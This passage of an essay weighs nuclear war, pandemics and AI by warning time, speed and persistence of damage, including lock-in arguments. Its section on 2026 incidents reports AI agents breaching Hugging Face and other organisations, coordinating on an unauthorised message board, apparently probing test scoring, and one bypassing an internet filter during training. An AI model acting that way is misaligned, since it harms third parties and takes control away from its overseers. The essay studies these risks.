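The disagreement depends on how likely governments are to act in any given year. Suppose a fast crisis becomes unstoppable after two years and governments have an even chance of stopping it in each year. Their chance of failing is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 percent. A slow crisis gives them forty years, but because nothing pressures them to act soon, the chance of effective action is only 2 percent a year. Their chance of failing is then 0.98 to the power of 40, or about 45 percent. If governments took the problem modestly more seriously and the yearly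 chance rose to 5 percent, they would fail only 13 percent of the time, and the slow crisis would be the safer one.

The example assumes that a correction works equally well in any year. It may work less well later, if industries have grown up around the cause of the problem and defend it. Arnscheidt and colleagues cite fossil fuel companies, which spread disinformation for decades and benefit from public subsidies. A slow build-up can also end quickly. Boin and colleagues note that a complex system may seem to be working at its best just before it tips into collapse, so intervention may look least necessary during the last good opportunity for it.

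### Neglect and probability are separate claims

People who want to give slow risks more weight may be claiming that others neglect these risks, or that the risks are as likely as sudden ones to cause an existential catastrophe. The ITN framework already accounts for neglect, because a slow risk that few people work on scores high on neglectedness. Giving it extra points for being slow would count the same fact twice.

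The research on creeping crises improves one part of that score, the forecast of future work. Ord and Cotton-Barratt favour early risks partly because they expect later ones to attract more help. Shifting baselines and unclear responsibility are reasons to expect less help than they assume. Suppose an assessor predicts that people will do 100 units of work on a slow risk before it becomes unstoppable, but they will do only 20. With logarithmic returns, an extra unit today is worth five times as much as the assessor thought.

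There is much less evidence for the claim about probability. The summary of *Governing Boring Apocalypses* in Beard and Hobson's anthology calls slower and indirect paths "potentially more likely" than explosive ones, but this is a conjecture, with no estimate of how often such paths occur. Arnscheidt and colleagues think the world is too complex for anyone to list all the possible outcomes, let alone agree on their probabilities. That uncertainty makes it equally hard to dismiss slow risks or to show that they are as likely as sudden ones.

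Neglect cannot make up for a very low probability. If a slow risk receives a hundredth of the money that a sudden one does but is a thousandth as likely to end in existential catastrophe, an extra dollar spent on it does a tenth as much good, again assuming logarithmic returns. Kuhlemann avoids this problem by questioning whether existential risks are dramatically more pressing than other global catastrophes. If she is right, a slow risk can be a high priority because of the lives it threatens, even if civilisation would certainly recover. But anyone who accepts Ord's view of what is at stake has to ask how much the slow process adds to the total chance of permanent loss, including by making a war or a pandemic harder to survive.

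## How much warning each risk gives

Ord would put more effort into a risk that unfolds fast and without a smaller disaster beforehand, whereas Kuhlemann thinks researchers already give sudden risks too much attention. Part of this dispute is factual. People can have very little time to act once a catastrophe has begun, even if earlier events gave decades of warning, so assessing nuclear war, pandemics and AI requires separate evidence on advance warning and on time to act.

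### Nuclear war

A missile launched from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one launched from a submarine near the coast might take half that. In that time officers have to detect the attack, assess it and brief the President, who must then choose a response, usually from a book of prepared plans. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) cites an estimate that this leaves the President less than 10 minutes to decide. It also cites Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, who said that land-based missiles would fire in two minutes and submarines in 15, and that nobody could reverse the order.

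These limits apply only to a president who wants to launch before the incoming warheads land. The current Congressional Research Service guide describes a dispute over whether the United States should keep that option. Critics say the time pressure could start a war by accident. Defenders answer that the president can always wait for better information, and that advisers today are unlikely to mistake an ambiguous signal for an all-out attack. Missiles on submarines might also survive a first strike. The 10-minute limit is therefore partly a matter of policy, and a government could extend it without giving up any weapons.

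The effects on climate and food would take longer. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) gives a range of weeks to more than a decade for the climate's response. Smoke in the upper atmosphere would dim the sun immediately, then cool the land quickly and the oceans slowly. Nobody could remove the smoke, but governments would have some time to ration grain and plant hardier crops. In the layered model of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, nuclear war leaves almost no time for response and somewhat more time for resilience.

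Earlier events have given a great deal of warning about nuclear war. In *Too Close for Comfort*, Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) list 13 occasions between 1962 and 2002 when they think someone nearly used nuclear weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the US Navy dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. Washington had told Moscow about the practice charges, but nobody had told the submarine's captain, Valentin Savitsky. He thought war might already have begun and wanted to attack. Firing the submarine's nuclear torpedo required the agreement of three senior officers, and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, persuaded him to wait for orders.

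In other cases, equipment gave false warnings. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused a US warning system to show 220 Soviet missiles, then 2,200. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was a minute away from informing President Carter when he learned that no other system had detected them. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system showed five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real first strike would involve far more, so he reported a false alarm. He learned 15 to 20 minutes later that he was right.

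This record is hard to turn into a probability. If each of the 13 incidents had a 1 percent chance of ending in a nuclear detonation, there was a 12 percent chance of at least one detonation. If each had a 10 percent chance, there was a 75 percent chance. The fact that none occurred makes the lower estimate more plausible but doesn't rule out the higher one. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that someone above Petrov might have reached the same conclusion, in which case his decision mattered less than it seems. They also note that little is publicly known about incidents in China or North Korea, so the true number of incidents may be higher.

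Nuclear war is therefore about as sudden as a catastrophe can be, but it isn't sharp. A near miss can attract new funding and staff only if people hear about it, though, and the full details of Petrov's case came out many years later.

### Natural and engineered pandemics

Covid-19 is the best recent measure of how fast a new disease can spread. The earliest known patients fell ill about three weeks before the first date in the table.

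| Date | Event | Days since first report |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | The World Health Organization (WHO) learns of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan | 0 |
| 11 January 2020 | Chinese scientists publish the virus's genome | 11 |
| 13 January 2020 | Thailand confirms the first case outside China | 13 |
| 23 January 2020 | China locks down Wuhan | 23 |
| 30 January 2020 | WHO declares an international emergency | 30 |
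| 11 March 2020 | WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic, with over 118,000 cases in 114 countries | 71 |
| 2 December 2020 | Britain authorises the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine | 337 |

Boin and colleagues called Covid-19 a slow crisis. The 71 days were much longer than a missile's flight, but much shorter than the 326 days between the publication of the genome and Britain's authorisation of a vaccine, which was extraordinarily fast for a vaccine.

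In 2021 the G7 countries backed the 100 Days Mission, which aims to make tests, treatments and vaccines available within 100 days of the start of a pandemic threat. If COVID-19 vaccine development had met that target, counting from the publication of the genome, a vaccine would have been ready on 20 April 2020. By then WHO had counted more than two million cases, so the vaccine would have come too late to stop the virus from spreading worldwide. It could still have saved many lives, since reported deaths rose about ninefold between that date and 2 December.

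The target remains out of reach in many areas, according to the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026). Research funding fell again in the 2024 financial year, with the steepest cuts in treatments, and many candidate products are stuck in early development. The Secretariat also finds that the arrangements for rapid activation need more testing. There is some progress, particularly in Africa, where nine national regulators now have WHO recognition and Rwanda has written the mission's commitments into its plan for 2026 to 2040.

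A deliberate release could leave even less time. If cases double every four days, a natural outbreak takes about 40 days to grow from one case to a thousand. An attacker who infected a thousand travellers at once would skip those 40 days. The attacker could also choose a pathogen with a long incubation period, or alter one so that existing vaccines wouldn't work.

Natural outbreaks such as SARS in 2003 gave warning of Covid-19, but it is less clear what would give warning of an engineered pandemic. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States and showed that someone with the right skills might attack with a biological weapon. But anthrax doesn't normally spread from person to person, so the letters gave more warning that someone might attack than that an attack could start a pandemic.

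Mirror bacteria are a more extreme case. Many of life's molecules could exist in left-handed or right-handed forms, and all known organisms use the same form of each in their proteins and DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Adamala and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, argue that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might largely fail to recognise such an organism, and that the viruses and microbes that keep bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. It could then cause deadly infections in many species and spread through the environment. They think building one would take at least a decade, and recommend that nobody try unless new evidence shows it would be safe.

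Mirror cells might cause no smaller disaster before a catastrophe, because a single escape could be enough. But scientists worked out the danger at least ten years ahead by reasoning about biology, and some of them, including Kate Adamala, gave up their own work towards mirror cells. Ord's test for sharpness wouldn't count this kind of warning, because nothing has gone wrong yet.

### How fast AI could accelerate

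For AI, the amount of warning depends partly on how quickly systems improve. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) considers what would happen if AI systems took over the research that produces better AI. Developers can use improved software for further research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. Progress that would otherwise take years might therefore take months or less, even without new hardware. The paper describes the evidence that this is possible as preliminary.

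Forecasters disagree about how likely a milder version is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study that asked for the probability that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two, measured at the 2018 to 2024 pace. The median answer was 20 percent among experts in AI forecasting and 8 percent among superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of prediction. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18 percent on the assumption that AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects. The report also gives reasons to expect slower progress. For example, researchers have to deal with ambiguous goals, and it can take a long time to find out whether a new algorithm has improved a model.

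Suppose a dangerous capability is three years away at the current pace. A government that needs 18 months to pass and enforce a rule has time to spare. If progress triples, the capability arrives in 12 months and the rule comes six months too late. Faster progress also makes warning shots less useful, because it leaves less time between systems that can cause a small disaster and systems that can cause a very large one. But if people lose influence through gradual disempowerment, there may be no sudden event, and the speed of AI research would be a poor guide to how long they have.

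### The AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, 2026).

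The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI found on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). By then, Hugging Face had already made the attack public. Detection that slow would come too late if a system could do irreversible harm within a week.

At the end of July, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed similar incidents. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that three models had broken into real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. One of them had made a malicious software package, which ran on 15 systems.

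These events fit the definition of a warning shot fairly well. AI agents went beyond their limits and got into real computers, and at OpenAI large numbers of them did so together. This is a smaller version of part of what people fear from a loss of control. The events are weaker evidence about systems that would try to gain lasting power over people, since passing a test doesn't require such power.

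The companies reacted quickly. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, one of its agents got around an internet filter during training and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for outside evaluators inside AI companies and a coordinated slowing of progress. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed that the industry should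 pace itself and promised to admit evaluators too.

Binding law changed much less. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). New York's law on advanced AI, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027, but it was final by April, when Mondaq published *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), before either company had disclosed anything. An EU amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed some duties for high-risk AI until December 2027 and others until August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

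### Will people respond to the right danger?

An optimist can point out that people had begun to respond to AI risk before these incidents. In his 2024 lecture, Ord said that growing public awareness of the dangers of advanced AI had already shifted government policy. The 2026 incidents then led companies to give up training time, which is expensive.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to halt the development of advanced AI, doubt that such warnings will be enough. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), they expect most warnings to be ambiguous because an AI weak enough to be safe will usually misbehave in unimpressive ways. They argue that a superintelligent AI wouldn't make a clumsy attempt that people could stop at the last moment. Any visible disaster would therefore come from a much weaker system, and people might learn the wrong lesson from it. For example, if a terrorist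 used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might say they needed to build a better AI quickly to defend against pandemics.

They also question whether developers understand AI well enough to learn from accidents. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers could trace the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line, because they understood every component. When an AI system misbehaves, developers retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong inside it.

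In August 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares predicted that when AIs tried a little harder to escape, it "won't be news". That was too pessimistic, since the Hugging Face attack made news around the world and led to pauses. They also predicted that people would learn the wrong lesson, and this has held up better. Much of the response focused on better containment, monitoring and auditing, and OpenAI began releasing its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. Whether this was the wrong lesson depends on whether better controls will also work on much more capable systems. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that they will.

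Competition may also keep people from slowing down, even when they take a warning seriously. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between developers and finds that a warning shot has little effect by itself, because a disaster would hurt both the winner and the loser.

Suppose two companies are racing to build a system that is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser. Whoever builds it, there is a 10 percent chance of a disaster, in which each company loses 200 and the winner gets no prize. The winner can expect 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 70, and the loser −0.1 × 200 = −20, so winning is better by 90. Now suppose a warning shot convinces both companies that they would each lose 1,000 in a disaster. The winner can then expect −10 and the loser −100, so winning is still better by 90.

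If each company thinks its rival's system would be twice as likely to cause a disaster as its own, the warning makes the race worse. The advantage of winning rises from 110 to 190, because each company has more reason to keep the other from building the system. The paper concludes that a warning helps only if it is severe enough to make governments or companies change the payoffs. In the first example, a law that made the builder alone pay another 900 after a disaster would remove the advantage of winning.

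But the warning does change whether both companies would accept a deal in which neither builds the system. Before the warning, the winner expected to gain 70 and would have refused. Afterwards both companies expect to lose, so both would do better under the deal, provided each could check that the other was keeping to it. A warning shot can therefore make an agreement possible even if it gives nobody a reason to stop alone.

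### What people did after Cuba and Covid-19

The Cuban missile crisis led to some lasting agreements. In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct communications link between their capitals, and in August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The three governments had been negotiating about tests since 1958, so the crisis sped up existing plans. But the arms race continued, and the Federation of American Scientists estimates that the world's stockpile more than doubled after the crisis, to about 70,000 warheads in 1986.

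The new link also did little about false alarms. Lewis and colleagues think the popular image of the hotline creates an illusion that leaders can communicate when it matters most. In November 1979 an exercise tape left in an American warning system produced signs of a Soviet attack. In 1980 NORAD, the North American air defence command, tightened its rules about the evidence needed to support a launch, but the faulty chip caused another false alarm that June. The new rules may still have helped, since stricter standards of evidence can keep a false alarm from starting a war even if they don't prevent the alarm.

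The response to Covid-19 has been uneven too. It spurred vaccine innovation, which Ord counts as a gain, and that knowledge will remain useful. WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak began, but in January 2026 they were still negotiating its annex on sharing pathogens and the resulting benefits. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat reports cuts by the United States, Britain, Germany and France. The United States closed Project NextGen, a programme of its biomedical research agency BARDA, as well as a network of centres for discovering antiviral drugs.

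Yudkowsky and Soares think the clearest missed opportunity was to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Experts could not rule out that a laboratory leak had caused the pandemic, few scientists did such work, and a ban would have had few drawbacks. Yet they found in August 2025 that the research continued largely unhindered around the world, although the United States seemed inclined to stop funding it. They add that the subject had become more politicised, so the pandemic may even have made a ban harder.

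BARDA itself is a better example of lasting action. Congress created it in 2006, after the anthrax letters and a scare over bird flu, and in 2020 it helped pay for the development of Covid-19 vaccines. Like the test ban, this suggests that warnings do the most good when people respond by creating a treaty or an institution before attention fades. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Soares conclude from the September 11 attacks that people who want to restrict AI should have their plans ready before a disaster. Iraq had little to do with the attacks, but American officials who already wanted to overthrow its government got their way afterwards.

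### How to settle the dispute

Speed does little to distinguish the three risks, because all of them could develop faster than institutions can respond. A president may have 10 minutes to respond in a nuclear crisis, Covid-19 spread worldwide long before there was a vaccine, and OpenAI took nine days to trace an attack to its own agents. The risks differ more in how much warning they give. Nuclear war has the longest record of near misses, and AI now has some serious incidents, but a contagious engineered pathogen might still arrive with no close precedent.

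How much this should affect the ranking depends on how long people keep responding to a warning. In the earlier example of a risk 10 years away, a warning after five years raised the work done from one unit a year to ten, for a total of 55 units. If the extra effort lasts only two years, the total falls to 28 units (5 + 20 + 3), and an extra unit of work today is worth about twice as much as it would be if the effort lasted. That is still only about a third of what it would be worth on a risk that gives no warning, so even a short-lived response is some reason to favour sharp risks. If people hardly respond at all, that reason disappears. So if Yudkowsky and Soares's pessimism is correct, lack of warning is a weaker criterion for ranking risks, even though early work on AI is more urgent.

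People remember the warnings that changed something, so a few famous cases can't show what response is typical. Researchers could list near misses and small disasters in many fields, choosing them without looking at what followed. They could then compare spending and regulation one, five and twenty years after each event with the trend before it. Ord would have good grounds for giving priority to risks that come without warning if the changes usually lasted until the next serious danger. If they usually faded within two or three years, risks with plenty of warning would need almost as much early work as those without.

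Some of the evidence on AI should arrive soon. OpenAI has said it will resume the paused training only when it is confident in additional safeguards, so outside evaluators could check what changed before it restarted. Governments could give the voluntary accord legal force or let it lapse. Developers could stage unauthorised actions by their own agents and measure how long staff take to notice and stop them, which would show whether nine days was exceptional.

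## How long the damage would last

Warning and speed affect how much people can do to stop a catastrophe. If people fail to stop it, the stakes depend on how long the damage lasts, which MacAskill calls its persistence. The worst of a nuclear winter might be over in little more than a decade, while extinction is permanent. The benefit of preventing a catastrophe can also be short-lived, because a civilisation that avoids one disaster may be destroyed by a later one.

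### Famine after a nuclear war

Hunger could kill many more people than the explosions, because soot from burning cities would block sunlight for years. The table shows four wars simulated with climate, crop and fishery models in a world of 6.7 billion people. A teragram is a million tonnes.

| War | Soot (teragrams) | Weapons | Killed directly | Without food at the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
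| India and Pakistan | 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan | 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| India and Pakistan | 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and its allies against Russia | 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

After the smallest war, the world's main crops would yield 7 percent fewer calories for about five years, a bigger drop than any since records began in 1961. After the largest, the loss would reach about 90 percent in the third and fourth years. Air over farmland would cool by up to 1.5°C after the smallest war and 14.8°C after the largest. The cooling would peak within two years and take more than ten years to fade.

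The death tolls depend heavily on what people do. The figures in the table assume that countries stop trading food, that stored food runs out in the first year, and that people eat half of the grain they now feed to animals. If people ate all of that grain, wasted nothing and shared food equally across the world, even the 47-teragram war would leave enough for everyone. The models leave out greenhouses, hardier crops and foods such as seaweed, which could save lives. But they also leave out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive contamination and extra ultraviolet light.

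The largest uncertainty may be the soot. The National Academies committee that reviewed the science in 2025 put fires and their emissions among the least understood steps. Nobody knows how well modern cities would burn after blasts had turned them to rubble, or how much smoke would rise high enough to stay up for years. Weather would remove any lower smoke within days or weeks. The committee also thought a country would be more likely to use about half of its arsenal than all of it, and its large-scale scenario has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half the number in the last row of the table. It ran no models of its own, so it offers no alternative death toll.

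Some of this uncertainty suggests that the damage could last longer. The committee warned that the oceans might stay cold for decades after the smoke cleared, and that growing ice could reflect enough sunlight to cause lasting ice-age conditions. However, estimates of the ocean's response rely on a single model of the Earth system. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes scientists as divided. More evidence may come from a panel with a United Nations mandate, which was preparing its own report in May 2026, according to *Discussion of the Effects of Nuclear War* (2026), a notice from the local disarmament group Salisbury CND.

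Even the worst case in the table leaves food for about 1.4 billion people, with Australia and New Zealand among the least affected countries. Based on the models, the famine would be a global catastrophe, but whether it would also be existential depends on what the survivors could rebuild.

### Recovery from collapse

The researcher Luisa Rodriguez argued in 2020 that civilisational collapse would be unlikely to lead directly to extinction, even if a war killed 90 percent of people, wrecked infrastructure and disrupted the climate. That would leave about 800 million of today's 8 billion people. Many of them would die in the following years, but others could live on stored food and salvaged goods while they relearned how to farm.

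Humanity could survive a catastrophe without recovering from it. One reason to expect recovery is that survivors would start with far more than the first farmers had, including domesticated crops, books, tools and scrap metal. If a population of 800 million grew by 0.5 percent a year, it would return to 8 billion after about 460 years. Starting from 800,000, it would take about 1,850 years. These delays are long in human terms but very short compared with a future that might last a million years.

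Haydn Belfield, who studies existential risk, was more cautious in a 2023 chapter on collapse and recovery. One reason is that nobody has seen a worldwide collapse. When the western Roman empire fell, other societies kept many of its skills alive and could later trade with the people who had lost them. After a global collapse there might be no such neighbours. Survivors would also lack the easily reached coal and oil that earlier generations burned, as Arnscheidt and colleagues pointed out. A civilisation that recovered might be crueller than the one it replaced, or might destroy itself with the same weapons a few centuries later.

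The chance of never recovering matters much more than the length of the delay. Suppose humanity has a million years ahead of it, and a collapse would delay everything by 2,000 years if people recover and destroy that whole future if they don't. With a 99 percent chance of recovery, the expected loss is 0.99 × 2,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 11,980 years, and more than four fifths of it comes from the 1 percent chance of failure. Historians can say a good deal about how long past recoveries took, but very little about the chance that people would never recover.

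What counts as recovery is also unclear. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that survivors could recover without rebuilding today's institutions or technologies, so long as they keep or regain the capacity for a viable future. By that standard, a world of small farming republics that went a thousand years without computers might still count as recovered if it could develop further.

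### A war that humanity survives

A nuclear war could do lasting harm even if the survivors rebuilt quickly, because it could be a risk factor for later catastrophes, as great-power war is in Ord's example. For instance, governments might race to build whatever weapon they thought would have won the war.

This effect could easily be larger than the direct one. Suppose the chance of a large nuclear war this century is 5 percent, and that such a war would raise the later risk of existential catastrophe from 15 to 25 percent. The after-effects of nuclear war would then add 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 0.5 percentage points, to existential risk. Ord's estimate of the direct risk from nuclear war was 1 in 1,000, or 0.1 points. Someone who funded work on nuclear war in proportion to the direct risk would spend a sixth as much as someone who used the combined figure of 0.6 points.

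The extra half point doesn't increase the total risk to humanity if the estimates for AI and pandemics already account for the possibility of a war. It should count towards the value of preventing the war, but adding it to those estimates would count it twice.

The after-effects might even reduce later existential risk. A war that destroyed the factories that make advanced chips could delay dangerous AI for decades, and a shocked world might accept inspections that it rejects today. The test ban that followed the Cuban missile crisis shows that fear can produce agreements. But delay helps only if people use the time well, and a country that had lost its universities and laboratories would have fewer people able to make AI safe. Deciding whether the war would raise or lower the risk means judging how politics would work after an unprecedented event, so the 10-point increase in the example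 could be far too high.

### What stands between a pandemic and extinction

A pandemic can kill most of humanity without causing extinction. A disease that infected 99 percent of people and killed 99 percent of those it infected would still leave about 160 million alive. Unlike a nuclear war, it would also leave buildings, farms and libraries standing. The Black Death killed roughly a third to a half of Europeans in a few years. The population took more than a century to recover, but states, universities and trade carried on.

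To cause extinction directly, a disease would have to get past several barriers. Some people would probably be resistant to it. Survivors would be further apart, so the disease would spread more slowly. Ships' crews, island communities and people in shelters could cut off contact, and scientists might have time to develop a treatment. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, anyone who argues that a catastrophe would cause extinction has to explain why each of these protections would fail, because a very high death toll doesn't show that by itself.

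Isolation is a strong barrier to extinction if each community's chance of survival is independent of the others'. If a thousand isolated communities each have a 99 percent chance of catching the disease and dying out, the chance that they all die out is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. But having many communities offers no protection if the same cause reaches all of them. An attacker might seek out survivors or release several diseases at different times. Mirror bacteria could reach communities that had closed their borders if they spread through soil and water and attacked crops as well as people.

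Survivors of a severe pandemic might still be too few or too scattered to last. A few hundred people in one place could die out through accidents, bad harvests or a shortage of partners, even after the disease had gone. Extinction could therefore come generations after the pandemic, and it might still be preventable, for instance by preparing refuges with enough people, seeds and equipment to start again.

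These barriers matter for ranking because they separate two kinds of work. Faster vaccines would save lives in almost any pandemic, while a well-stocked refuge would do little in an ordinary one but might allow humanity to survive the worst. Extinction can't be reversed, so a donor concerned mainly with persistence has a reason to pay for the refuge, even though it will probably never be needed.

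### How AI could make a regime last

Dictatorships have always ended so far. In his 2025 essay for Forethought, MacAskill gives some of the reasons. Rulers die, they can't fully control what the next generation values, and they can't build institutions that reliably carry out their wishes after they are gone. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could remove these limits. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly any mental task a person can. MacAskill sets out their argument as a series of steps:

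1. A dominant country, alliance or world government adopts a constitution, which can be as detailed as it likes.
2. It trains an AGI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
3. It gives that AGI the power to enforce it, for example by designing every military and police robot to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from building robots that don't.
4. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single accident can destroy them all.
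5. It reloads the original from time to time, to check that the versions in use haven't drifted from their goal.

The last two steps are possible because people can copy digital information exactly. If each digit in a stored copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of error between checks, and errors are independent, keeping the majority version of three copies leaves a given digit wrong about 3 times in a million. With five copies, this falls to about 1 in 100 million. The regime can make errors as rare as it wants by adding copies and checking them more often. Finnveden and his co-authors therefore think such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years or more.

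The process doesn't require a single world power. MacAskill suggests that two rivals could build AGIs to enforce a treaty between them, provided each could verify what the other's machines would do. People might also lock in the future without a constitution. A ruler might live indefinitely, or design citizens who sincerely approve of the regime. If star systems were much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settled them first might keep them forever.

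Temporary power could also become permanent. MacAskill describes a world government that is secure for ten years, uses them to secure the next 20, and then uses those to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how fast the regime's risk of collapse falls. If the risk stays at 10 percent per period, the regime has only a 35 percent chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years, and it will eventually fall. But if the risk starts at 10 percent and halves each period, the regime has about an 81 percent chance of lasting forever.

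MacAskill isn't confident that any of this will happen. He estimates that the variance in how good the future could be, a measure of how open it is, will shrink by about a third this century. He attributes most of that reduction to events other than extinction or AI takeover.

### Objections to lock-in

Some people who take lock-in seriously admit that the evidence for it is thin. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky lists lock-in among the weakest parts of his case that this century could be the most important in history. He called his discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and had relied partly on informal notes by Riedel, who later developed the argument in a paper with Finnveden and Shulman. That paper is more thorough, but nobody has built an AGI-run institution, so nobody has seen whether one could resist change for even ten years.

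MacAskill compares the present to molten glass, which people can shape until it cools. History offers little support for this pattern of early flexibility and later rigidity. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls the pattern contentious, along with his claims that society is unusually flexible today and that people can shape its future values. In a newer essay, MacAskill answers that constant change in the past doesn't guarantee constant change in the future, just as a roulette ball is unpredictable until it settles in a slot. The comparison shows that a long period of change can end, but it gives no reason to think that this one will, so the argument has to rest on what AI could do.

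The technical steps are also open to dispute. Step 2 works only if people can give an AGI exactly the goal they intend. If they can't, careful copying will preserve the mistake. Exact copies also don't settle how a constitution applies to circumstances its writers never imagined, and reloading the original helps only if it can understand the world after a thousand years of change. Large organisations often decay from within, through internal conflict and bad information, and a government run by AI might decay in new ways. Distance also becomes an obstacle once people settle other stars, since a message to a colony 1,000 light years away takes 1,000 years to arrive.

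On Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* adds that even a power that ruled Earth's civilisation for a very long time would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, so its rule would not last forever. That hardly affects the ranking of risks, because a billion years of tyranny is close enough to permanent for any decision people have to make now. The post's more practical complaint is that MacAskill wants a central power strong enough to halt change for a while and limit competition between values. Such a power could itself be the start of a lock-in.

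Sienicki and Sienicki say that a loss of human control is an existential catastrophe only if there is no realistic way to restore it. People living under the new regime after a takeover could not be certain that control was impossible to restore. Greaves considers definitions based on expected value, which avoid this problem. Under these definitions, a takeover can count as an existential catastrophe on the day it happens if it greatly lowers the expected value of the future, even if the regime might later fall. A takeover with a 90 percent chance of being permanent is then nearly as bad, in expectation, as one that is certain to be permanent.

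### How long the benefit of lower risk lasts

The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that if later centuries stay as dangerous as this one, reducing existential risk this century is much less valuable than many people think.

In his simplest model, every century is worth the same and carries the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r, the next as well with probability (1 − r)², and so on. Adding these probabilities gives the expected number of centuries:

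(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r) ÷ r

At a risk of 20 percent per century, humanity can expect to survive for 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 centuries. If all of this century's risk were removed, humanity would be certain to survive this century and could then expect four more, for a total of 5. Even eliminating this century's risk therefore adds one century, not millions of years.

If the risk is the same in every century, eliminating this century's risk adds one century to the expected future, however high the risk is. At 50 percent, the expected number of centuries rises from 1 to 2, and at 1 percent from 99 to 100. The greater danger in later centuries exactly offsets the greater danger removed from this one, although people who think extinction is very likely often conclude that preventing it is more valuable. A cut of fixed size is less valuable when the risk is higher. Lowering this century's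 risk from 20 to 19 percent removes a twentieth of it and adds 0.05 centuries, or five years, while lowering it from 1 percent to zero adds a hundred years.

Five more years for all of humanity would still be an enormous benefit, but one that other good causes might match, unlike a million years. The benefit is only moderately larger if the future improves. If the second century is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on, removing this century's 20 percent risk adds as much value as five centuries like the first, instead of one.

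Permanent reductions in risk do much more good than temporary ones. Halving the risk in every century, from 20 to 10 percent, raises the expected number of centuries humanity survives from 4 to 9, a gain of five. Removing the risk for only one century adds one. A test ban or safety institution that lasts can therefore be worth more than a larger effort that ends with the current generation.

Thorstad's argument doesn't by itself change how this century's extinction risks rank against each other. If nuclear war, pandemics and AI could each end humanity, preventing any of them would save the same short future, so the value of preventing each one falls by the same proportion. The argument does weaken the case for ranking any of them far above problems whose harm is large but temporary.

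### The time of perils

The usual reply is that the risk won't stay constant. The astronomer Carl Sagan called the present a time of perils, in which humanity has gained the power to destroy itself but hasn't yet learned to control that power. Ord takes a similar view in *The Precipice*. If humanity survives this period and the risk then falls, it could have a very long future.

How much this helps depends on how soon and how far the risk falls. The table shows how many expected centuries humanity gains from removing this century's risk, assuming a risk of 20 percent per century during the time of perils and a constant lower risk afterwards.

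| Length of the time of perils, including this century | Later risk of 1 percent per century | Later risk of 0.01 percent per century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 20 | 2,000 |
| 10 centuries | 3.6 | 269 |
| 20 centuries | 1.3 | 30 |
| 50 centuries | 1.0 | 1.0 |

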